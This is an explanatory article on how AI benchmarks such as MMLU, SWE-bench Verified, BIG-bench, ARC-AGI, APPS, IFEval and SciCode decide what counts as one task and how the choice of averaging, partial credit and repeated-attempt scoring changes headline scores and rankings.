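# What Counts as One Task: How AI Benchmarks Divide, Count and Weight Their Items

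## What a benchmark counts

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do and to compare systems. The result is usually the percentage of problems solved. In a school arithmetic test, each sum counts as one problem. It is much less obvious what counts as one problem when the work is to edit a video, repair a program or break into a computer network, because each of these jobs splits into smaller ones and forms part of a larger one. Someone has to decide where one problem stops and the next begins, and the percentage depends on that decision.

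### Models, agents and attempts

Most of the systems that benchmarks test today are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Developers train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. A model can answer a question on its own. For longer work, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and run it in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. A model running in such a loop is called an agent.

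Engineers call the surrounding software the harness, or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and model together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that changing only the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

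A task is a piece of work with a starting state, an instruction and a test of success. For example, a model might be given a code base with a bug and told to fix it, and it succeeds if certain checks pass. One run of a model on one task is an attempt. Models answer a little differently each time, so evaluators often make several attempts. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, each model gets eight attempts at every task, so the 200 attempts in each setting come from only 25 tasks. Evaluators can average the attempts or use a stricter measure, such as counting only the tasks a model gets right on every attempt. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five of its attempts. Its average over all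 attempts cannot be lower than that and is very likely higher.

An item is the smallest unit that receives its own score. In a multiple-choice exam, each question is both a task and an item. A longer task may have steps, which are parts that a grader can check separately. If each step gets its own score, each step is an item. Graders of open-ended work often use a list of requirements, such as "the report gives the correct total", and each requirement is a rubric criterion. Tasks that share a template, a source or a setting form a task family. A suite is a collection of tasks whose results evaluators report together, and the headline number is the single figure that summarizes the whole suite.

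Benchmark terms have no standard meanings. Anthropic uses "task" for a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. In the model evaluation entry in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, a task is a kind of exercise, such as multiplying three-digit integers, and a researcher might write 1,000 problems to test it. According to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, has 204 tasks, each a set of at least 32 examples. In *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union prefer "test item" and "trial", and warn in a footnote that others use "benchmark" and "evaluation" differently. So "the model solved 60% of tasks" can describe very different amounts of work, depending on what counts as a task.

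### Two averages

The commonest headline number is the item average. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, describes the usual single accuracy figure as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items (NIST is the US standards agency). If there are $N$ items and item $i$ has the score $x_i$, which is 1 for right, 0 for wrong, or a fraction in between, then

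$$\text{item average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i .$$

For a group average, the evaluator sorts the items into $G$ groups, such as school subjects or task families, takes the mean inside each group, and then takes the mean of those means. With $n_g$ items in group $g$,

$$\text{group average} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} x_i\right).$$

Papers often call the item average the micro-average and the group average the macro-average. The two are equal when all the groups are the same size. Otherwise, one item can move the item average by $1/N$ and the group average by $1/(G\,n_g)$, so in the group average an item in a small group counts for more than one in a large group. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual training data, uses the group average to keep categories with many benchmarks from dominating the total.

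The size of the effect can be seen in MMLU, an exam with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The main test set has roughly 14,000 of these questions, with at least 100 per subject. In a group average, every subject counts for 1/57 of the score, or 1.8%. In an item average, a subject with only 100 questions counts for about 0.7%. Neither weighting is correct in general, and the choice depends on whether one wants each question or each subject to count equally.

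### Four projects, twenty steps

Suppose a model attempts four projects of five steps each and gets 5, 5, 4 and 4 steps right. It scores 90% if the benchmark counts steps (18 of 20), but 50% if it counts finished projects (2 of 4), because it made one mistake in each of the other two. A reader who sees only the 90% may think the model nearly always finishes a project, and one who sees only the 50% may think it fails badly on half of them.

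*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, has 133 tasks and 1,123 rubric criteria, with 4 to 13 criteria per task. The best model in one setting met 81% of the criteria on average. The leading agents met most of the criteria even on tasks they failed.

### Boundary, denominator and weight

Three separate choices lie behind any such figure. The boundary is where one unit ends. The denominator is the set of units out of which the evaluator counts successes. The weight is how much each unit contributes to the total. People run them together because all three end up inside one percentage, but an evaluator can change any of them and leave the others alone, as the tally shows:

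| Change to the tally | Item average over steps | Group average over projects | Finished projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Split each step of the fourth project in two (8 of 10 right) | 88% | 90% | 50% |
| Leave out the first project | 87% | 87% | 33% |

Splitting the steps of the fourth project changes what counts as one item. The item average falls by two points because a project with one error now supplies ten of the 25 steps. The group average doesn't change, because each project still has a quarter of the weight. Leaving out the first project changes the denominator and lowers the figure in every column.

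Evaluators do leave tasks out, often for practical reasons. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore new software, reports results on an 82-task offline subset of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work. This is legitimate, and the paper states it openly, but a model that solved 57 of the 82, or 70%, could score anywhere from 53% to 77% on the full 108, depending on the 26 tasks it never tried. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the connection to a model fails halfway through a question. The evaluator can mark the question wrong, try again or drop it. In an experiment on the companies that host models, Epoch AI marked such errors as failures after up to three retries, but it normally clears them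 before it publishes a score.

How a benchmark weights its items can change which model ranks first. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture with 31 prompts, gives two averages for each model. When every prompt counts equally, Kimi K3 leads GPT-5.6 by 53.1% to 52.6%. When every available point counts equally, so that prompts with more points weigh more, GPT-5.6 leads by 54.3% to 52.9%. Both models' scores vary so widely from prompt to prompt that neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better, but a leaderboard would still rank one above the other. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), queries with fewer statements to check tended to be easier, so counting every query equally instead of every statement raised all three models' scores by about three points, though it left their order unchanged. Reweighting tends to reorder models whose scores were already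 close, and it can shift scores even when the order holds.

### Rankings, trends and danger thresholds

How a benchmark counts its items matters because people seldom read a score as a fact about a particular list of questions. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that people turn a result such as 430 out of 500 into a claim about a hidden property of the system, such as reasoning or coding ability, and then use that claim to deploy a model, rank laboratories or certify safety.

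In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a widely followed index that combines several benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon came next with 60 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. A one-point gap could easily depend on how the index weights its benchmarks. A model that ranks high can also fail at whole jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real work from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

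The choice of unit also affects trends. Anthropic cites a rise on SWE-bench Verified from 40% to more than 80% in a single year. A solution on that benchmark counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked, so the percentages measure whole repairs. If individual tests were counted instead, the same models' scores would probably start higher and rise less.

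The choice of unit matters most when a score helps decide whether a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts many of its tests by the danger level they help to assess. OpenAI concluded that both GPT-6.2 models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In a cyberattack test, the right unit depends on whether the evaluator is worried about an agent acting alone or one working with a human attacker. An agent that completes four of the five stages of an attack has not broken into anything, so a score by stages would exaggerate what it can do alone. But a human attacker might be able to supply the missing stage, and then a count of complete attacks would understate the danger.

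### A lead of 5.5 points

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it reported that the model scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. To interpret that difference, readers need to know what the benchmark counts as one task.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted *Agents' Last Exam* to ask for whole deliverables that would take an expert substantial time. They considered applying a colour filter to a video too narrow, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another about right, because it takes tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching. They distinguish a workflow, which is a professional procedure from start to finish, from an instance, which is one runnable case of it with its own input files. The whole collection has 960 workflows and 1,490 instances, and a "task" in the scores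 is an instance. One manufacturing workflow has 18 instances, each a different workpiece, all scored by the same program.

Astra's 5.5-point lead is on a partial-credit measure, IBTimes UK reports. An agent can earn part of a task's mark, but on many tasks it gets zero if it fails a basic check, such as whether a file opens without error. An agent can have a higher mean score than another but fewer full passes. In the original results, on the easiest tier of 67 tasks, the harness Codex running GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 64.7% and full marks on 38.1% of tasks. ALE-Claw, a simpler harness that Sun and colleagues built, ran the same model to a higher mean score, 67.4%, but got full marks on fewer tasks, 32.8%. Astra's lead therefore doesn't establish which of the two newer models fully completes more tasks.

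The two scores also cover different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which Fable's run had used a fallback model. If a model averages 60% on 113 tasks, full marks on nine more would raise its score by about three points, and zeros would lower it by more than four. Including the nine tasks would probably not erase Astra's 5.5-point lead, but it could change the lead substantially.

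The 122 tasks in this comparison may leave out the original paper's hardest tier. The two easier tiers hold 67 and 55 tasks, which add up to 122, though the match could be a coincidence. Codex with GPT-5.5 had mean scores of 64.7%, 36.0% and 11.2% on the three tiers. Its pooled score is about 52% on the two easier tiers and about 42% on all three.

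## How test suites decide what one task is

Sun and colleagues sized the tasks in Agents' Last Exam by judging how much work each one should involve. Most designers don't choose a size so directly. They make a series of smaller decisions, and the size of a task follows from them:

- The starting state and materials. A model might get a single question or a code base with thousands of files. Any work the designer does in advance, such as finding the relevant file, drops out of the task.
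- The instruction. If it leaves out the goal, working out the goal becomes part of the task.
- The check of success. It might be a matching letter, a set of software tests or a person's verdict.
- Where to split a long job. Each piece can get its own score, or the whole job can get one.
- When a variant counts as a new task. Changing the numbers in a sum may or may not produce a second problem.
- Which candidates to drop. Designers usually collect far more material than they keep, and their filters decide what kind of work is left.

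Four well-known suites settled these questions in very different ways.

### MMLU: one exam question

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) calls each of MMLU's 57 subjects a task, but each item is one multiple-choice question. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, so the people who wrote the questions had already decided where each one ended. The prompt gives the question and four options, sometimes after a few solved examples, and the model has to pick the right letter. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-form answers are hard to mark and have no standard measure.

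Hendrycks and colleagues had more freedom in deciding how to divide the subjects. Psychology appears once at high school level and once at professional level, so it counts twice in a group average. They don't justify having 57 subjects, though they remark that an older benchmark has 57 Atari games. They also note that even the smallest subject has more test questions than most exams for people.

Each item in the moral scenarios subject asks for two judgments. In one example, reproduced in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other. The model must say in which scenarios, if any, the narrator does something clearly wrong. The options are the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", so a model that judges only one scenario correctly gets no credit.

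If a model judges each scenario correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it judges both scenarios in a pair correctly with probability $p^2$. A model that judges 80% of scenarios correctly would then score 64% on pairs. Scoring each scenario separately would also raise the expected score for guessing from 25% to 50%.

Splitting each item into its two judgments would also change the subject's weight in an average over items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* lists 895 items, about 6.4% of the test questions. As 1,790 single judgments, they would make up about 12%, while the subject's weight in an average over subjects would stay at 1/57. Hendrycks and colleagues give no reason for pairing the scenarios, which came from an earlier dataset of everyday moral judgments. They may have done it to give each item four options, like the rest of the exam.

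Pairing may also make each judgment harder. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) tested this by joining single questions from existing benchmarks into pairs. On WMDP-bio, a set of biology questions, Ivanov and Volkov calculated the drop in score per individual question, so it should reflect more than the need to get two answers right. The drop ranged from 1.2% for Mistral Large to 31.6% for GPT-4o mini, relative to each model's score on single questions.

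The layout of the answers also mattered. When the models chose from one list of combined answers, as in moral scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro's drop grew from 2.6% to 16.8%. Training GPT-4o mini on paired questions about another subject reduced its drop on the original layout to 23.7%, so unfamiliarity with paired questions explains some of the loss. These are 2024 models, and Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models to do better. Even so, a low score on moral scenarios can't be attributed to poor moral judgment alone.

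MMLU is still in use, but it no longer separates the best models well, and other researchers have revised it. MMLU-Pro, as Wolfe describes it, merges the 57 subjects into 14, offers ten options instead of four, and drops 5,886 questions that most of the eight models tested answered correctly. With fewer subjects, each one counts about four times as much in an average across subjects. MMLU-Redux keeps the 57 subjects, and its reviewers checked 100 questions from each. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and flagged 57% of the virology questions they checked.

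MMLU-Pro has also become easier for models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that models released after June 2024 score markedly higher on MMLU-Pro than models from before November 2023 did on the original MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's questions are harder.

### SWE-bench Verified: one merged change

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made one task out of each suitable merged pull request from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed code change, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. The model gets the code as it stood before the change and the text of the related issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, and has to edit the code.

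To solve a task, the model must pass every one of its tests without seeing them. A task has about 120 tests on average, including about nine that failed before the human fix. Jimenez and colleagues wanted problems that were hard to solve but easy to check, so they built tasks from merged changes, which come with a working solution and tests.

Early scores depended heavily on which files the model was shown. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, solved 2.0% of the tasks when a search program chose the files. It solved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human fix had edited, so finding the right files was evidently a good part of the task.

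Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept 2,294 as tasks. Each had to resolve an issue, edit the project's tests, and make at least one test go from failing to passing. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers then reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, with three developers on each. One serious objection was enough to exclude a task, and this review removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest.

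GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original suite and 33.2% on the new one. Some of that rise came from the new suite's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

The filters also affect what kind of programming the score measures. Brand and Denain (2025) argue in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the filters favour small, isolated bugs. Reviewers estimated that around 90% of the tasks would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour to fix. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks, and the five largest projects supply over 80%. In the original suite, Django's share was 37%, or 850 of the 2,294 tasks, by Epoch AI's count. Because every task counts equally, the overall score depends heavily on how well a model handles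 Django. If each of the 12 projects counted equally, Django's weight would fall to about 8%.

A merged pull request can contain several pieces of work. One in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with the same function. The SWE-bench Verified task made from it describes only one of these issues, but its tests cover all three. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models often fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two. If each issue were a separate task, this pull request would yield three tasks, and a patch that fixed only the described bug would solve one of them.

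The SymPy task came up in an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and in 35.5% they required specific details of the solution, such as the name of a new function. Including other faults, 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had serious flaws. Those 82 make up 16% of the suite, well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

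Changing how patches are checked can change the score as much as changing the task boundary. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025. The maintainers judged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests not good enough to merge. They also rejected about a third of the original human changes, which the projects had once accepted. After METR adjusted for this, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was still 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. The gap does not show that the models were incapable of mergeable work, because they had no chance to revise their patches after comments, as a human programmer normally would.

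OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Besides the faulty tests, OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the human fix or details of the description for some tasks, so the models had probably seen them in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch AI still runs it, using the 484 tasks that work reliably on its systems.

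### BIG-bench: one dataset

In BIG-bench, a task is a whole dataset. Researchers proposed tasks on GitHub, and reviewers accepted or rejected them on criteria such as correctness and difficulty. About 80% of the tasks are lists of examples with answers. The rest are programs that can query the model over several turns.

Tasks in such different formats have no measure in common. As Wolfe explains, each task therefore has one main measure, along with a low and a high reference score. If a model's result on task $t$ is $x_t$, its rescaled score is

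$$s_t = 100 \times \frac{x_t - \text{low}_t}{\text{high}_t - \text{low}_t},$$

and the headline number is the mean of $s_t$ over all the tasks. This is a group average in which every dataset counts equally. One example in a 32-example task, the smallest size allowed, weighs 100 times as much as one in a task with 3,200 examples, apart from the effect of rescaling.

Some tasks also contain subtasks. Suppose one contributor submits ten kinds of arithmetic as subtasks of a single task, while another submits ten kinds of word puzzle as ten tasks. The puzzles then get ten times the weight of the arithmetic, only because the contributors grouped their work differently. Counting every subtask as a task would fix this case but give extra weight to whoever split their material most finely. If every example counted equally, the largest datasets would dominate.

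The datasets have no common measure, which is a good practical reason to score each one separately first. But this doesn't determine how much material belongs in one dataset, which contributors had wide discretion to decide.

BIG-bench Hard is a selection of 23 BIG-bench tasks that excludes those with too many subtasks and includes only tasks on which models did worse than people. By early 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores on both BIG-bench and BIG-bench Hard. A successor, BIG-bench Extra Hard, replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that calls for similar reasoning. The new tasks have 200 questions each, except for one that has 120, so averaging over questions would give almost the same score as averaging over tasks.

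### ARC-AGI: from a puzzle to a level

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests that require no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, or in some puzzles to more than one.

François Chollet, who created the ARC series, originally counted a puzzle as solved only if every test grid was right, with three tries at each. The later ARC Prize competitions gave two tries and scored each test grid separately. A model that solves one of two grids gets nothing under the original rule and half the points under the competition rule. In the competitions, a two-grid puzzle has twice the weight of a one-grid puzzle.

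Puzzles also take longer to solve than they used to. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the third version replaces the puzzles with games, the first major change of format since 2019. The instruction tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but gives no rules and doesn't explain what winning involves. Each game has at least six levels. A preview competition ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes. In the full version, the number of actions is central to the score.

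For a completed level $\ell$, let $a_\ell$ be the number of actions the agent took and $h_\ell$ the human baseline, which is a middling result among the people who finished the level (the third best of five, for example). The level's score is

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right),$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. This is the official scoring program's rule, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. The equation printed in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

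Level 2 then counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. If the agent completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, the game's score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right).$$

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The benchmark score is the mean over games. Suppose an agent completes the first three levels of a six-level game, using twice as many actions as the human baseline on each:

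| Rule | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Only finished games count | 0% |
| Every level counts equally | 50% |
| Later levels count more | 29% |
| Later levels count more, and efficiency counts (the official rule) | 7% |

The foundation scores each level separately because levels vary in length. In one game the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first fewer than five, so a count of actions over the whole game would mostly measure performance on the sixth level. Separate scores also show where an agent gets stuck. The first level has the lowest weight because it serves as a tutorial and an agent can sometimes finish it by chance. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise agents that try everything until something works.

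Games count equally in the final score, however many levels they have. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, and an average over levels would give more weight to games with more levels.

The foundation also has an unusually explicit rule for variants. It treats two games as probably too similar to count separately if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. SWE-bench has no comparable rule, and two similar bug fixes from the same project count as two tasks. To choose its games, the foundation tested 414 candidate games, each on ten members of the public. It considered a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level, and the final collection has 135 games.

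The foundation believes that developers have, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions. It planned to run its ARC-AGI-2 competition for the last time in 2026. Leading models scored below 1% on the games when the third version came out in March 2026. Researchers were still using that version in the autumn, and both *Schema* and *VISTA* report results on its 25 public games. The foundation does not accept those results as evidence of general progress, because the public games are easier and anyone can prepare a system for them.

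### Practical limits on the size of a task

All four suites rely mainly on automated checks, so a piece of work can become a task only if it ends in something a program can recognise, such as a letter, a matching grid or a set of passing tests. BIG-bench Hard kept only tasks with multiple-choice answers or answers that a program could match exactly. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, uses trained reviewers instead, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive.

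Human testing also limits how long a task can be. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation paid people $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, so trying a week-long game on ten people would have been far too expensive. The designers aimed for games that people could finish in about 20 minutes, and testers were asked to stop a game after about that long.

The reviewers for SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each fix would take instead of timing anyone. Brand and Denain report a check by METR in which engineers fixed four bugs that the reviewers had put at under 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four bugs are too few to correct the estimates for the whole suite, but they suggest that some tasks take several times longer than estimated.

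Ready-made divisions save a lot of work. Jimenez and colleagues could sort through 90,000 pull requests largely automatically because programmers had already separated their work into changes, each with its own tests. But those programmers divided their work for their own convenience, and it made sense for them to fix three related SymPy issues in one pull request. The ARC Prize Foundation had no existing material to divide, so it set up a game studio and had to decide how long a game should be and when two games were really different.

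## All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

When a task has several parts, its designers need a rule for combining the results into one score. All-or-nothing scoring, which SWE-bench uses, counts a task as solved only if every part is right. Partial credit gives the task a fraction of the full score for the parts that are right. In simple cases, one can calculate the difference between the two scores.

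### The arithmetic

Suppose a project has $k$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If success on one step has no bearing on the others, the probability of getting them all right is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = p^k .$$

If a project has ten steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right finishes 35% of its projects and a model that gets 95% right finishes 60%, so a 5-point gap in steps becomes a 25-point gap in finished projects.

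Under this formula, all-or-nothing scoring spreads strong models apart and squeezes weak ones together near zero. A small gain in $p$ raises the share of finished projects by about $k\,p^{k-1}$ times that gain. For ten steps, this factor is about 6 when $p$ is 95%, 1 when $p$ is 77%, and 0.02 when $p$ is 50%. This is one way that steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. The formula $p^k$ is also the simplest model of why success falls as tasks get longer.

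Failures are seldom independent in practice. At one extreme, they always come together: the model gets all ten steps right in 90% of projects and all ten wrong in the rest. It then finishes 90% of its projects, so the probability of finishing is just $p$. At the other extreme, the failures never overlap, and a model that gets 90% of steps right makes exactly one mistake in every project and finishes none. In general,

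$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-k(1-p)\bigr)\ \le\ P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed})\ \le\ p .$$

A model that gets 95% of steps right could finish anywhere from 50% to 95% of the projects. It could therefore finish fewer projects than a model that gets only 90% of steps right, if the weaker model's mistakes are concentrated in a few projects.

Failures often cluster because some projects are harder than others. Suppose a model gets every step right in the easy half of its ten-step projects and 80% of steps right in the hard half. It averages 90% of steps but finishes 55% of the projects, well above the 35% that the formula gives when all steps are equally hard.

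The opposite rule counts a project as a success if any part succeeds. This makes sense for a search in which one good result is enough. With independent parts,

$$P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^k ,$$

because the only way to fail is to fail $k$ times. A 10% chance on each of ten tries becomes a 65% chance overall. If the successes always come together, it stays at 10%.

| Success rate on each part | All ten parts succeed | At least one of ten succeeds |
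|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

### Repeated attempts

The same two formulas apply when the $k$ parts are attempts at one task instead of steps within it. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass@k can only rise as $k$ grows, while the stricter measure, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, can only fall.

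Evaluators usually estimate both from a larger number of attempts. If a model succeeded on $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, then among all the ways of choosing $k$ of those attempts,

$$\text{share with a success} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{share with only successes} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

For a model that succeeded on 3 of 10 attempts, the first share is 71% at $k=3$ and the second is 0.8%.

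Across a whole benchmark, repeated attempts are far from independent, because a model tends to solve the same tasks each time and fail the others. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) provides evidence from a set of 10,000 programming problems taken from coding websites. GPT-Neo, an early open model, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems with one program each and 5.5% with the best of five. If each attempt had an independent 3.9% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 18%. The five programs came from a single search for likely answers, so they were probably similar.

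Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one attempt, 9.7% with five and 25% with a thousand. It failed three-quarters of the problems on all thousand attempts. If it had had a 4.1% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved practically all of them within a thousand attempts.

The scoring rule matters for strong models too. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions in its spreadsheet test right on all five attempts, but its average success rate across attempts could be as high as 92.5%, because it may have succeeded on up to four attempts at each of the other questions. Which figure is more useful depends on whether someone checks the work. A high pass@k is of little use unless someone can tell the good attempts from the bad ones. A user who runs a spreadsheet job once and trusts the answer needs the model to succeed every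 time.

### Tests passed and programs that work

APPS has two official scores. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the model's program for problem $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 if it fails, with $P$ problems and $C_i$ tests for problem $i$. Then

$$\text{test-case average} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{1}{C_i}\sum_{j=1}^{C_i}x_{ij}, \qquad \text{strict accuracy} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\prod_{j=1}^{C_i}x_{ij} .$$

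The test-case average is a group average that treats each problem as a group. Strict accuracy multiplies the test results within each problem instead of averaging them, so one failed test gives the whole problem a score of zero. Problems in the test set have about 21 tests on average.

On introductory problems, GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests, but its strict accuracy was only 3.9%. On the hardest problems, which came from programming competitions, it passed 6.5% of the tests and solved no problems. At the middle level, which had 3,000 problems, the two scoring rules ranked the models differently. GPT-Neo passed more tests than GPT-2, an older model (9.9% against 9.1%), but solved about 17 problems to GPT-2's 21 or so. That difference is too small to show which model was better.

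Hendrycks and colleagues included the test-case average in APPS because strict accuracy might hide improvement in models that could barely program. They expected researchers to drop the average once models became capable enough. Within two months, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, reported only strict accuracy on APPS.

A program can pass some tests without doing anything useful. For example, a program that always prints "YES" may pass about half the tests for a yes-or-no problem. Strict accuracy can also give credit to wrong programs when a problem has few tests. GPT-Neo passed 12 problems that had only two tests each, but Hendrycks and colleagues read the programs and found that 8 were wrong. They reported a false-positive rate below 1% by dividing the 8 by all of the nearly 900 two-test problems. Among the 12 that the model was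 credited with solving, the rate was two-thirds.

### Instructions followed and prompts fully followed

The gap between the two scores is much smaller when each task has few parts. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The paper reports the share of instructions that a model followed and the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. GPT-4 scored 83.6% on instructions and 76.9% on prompts, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, scored 55.8% and 43.1%.

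The prompts contain 834 instructions, or about 1.5 each. Using 1.5 as a rough value for $k$ in $p^k$ gives 76% for GPT-4 and 42% for PaLM 2 S, close to the measured figures, so failures on IFEval seem to have been roughly independent. By 2024, the strongest models followed every instruction in 80–82% of prompts (*Eureka*, 2024).

The two scores can move by different amounts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares ways of training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict several tokens at once. One method, Dual-MTP, beat ordinary training by 2.22 points on prompts but only 0.96 points on instructions. It fully satisfied 12 more prompts while following only 8 more instructions. This is possible because its failed prompts contained more mistakes on average. Each method had only one evaluation run, so a difference this small could be chance.

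*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports a single IFEval figure, the average of the prompt and instruction scores under both strict and lenient checks. Readers can't tell whether a gain in that average came from following more instructions or from making the same number of mistakes in fewer prompts.

### Subproblems and whole scientific problems

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) has longer tasks. Scientists turned research code, much of it from their own everyday work, into 80 main problems and divided these into 338 subproblems, each of which asks for one Python function. A main problem counts as solved only if every function is right and the combined program works. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the subproblems and 4.6% of the main problems, or three of the 65 main problems in the test set. GPT-4o solved 25.0% of the subproblems and 1.5%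 of the main problems, or one of the 65.

By July 2026 the best public scores had stalled at around 60% of subproblems. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked each test problem and found that much of the difficulty came from faults in the benchmark. Some reference answers were wrong, and some problems left a choice open but accepted only one version of the answer. These faults could cause correct solutions to fail in 155 of the 287 subproblems they kept, or 54%. Because failing one subproblem means failing the whole problem, the faults affected 58 of the 64 main problems, or 91%.

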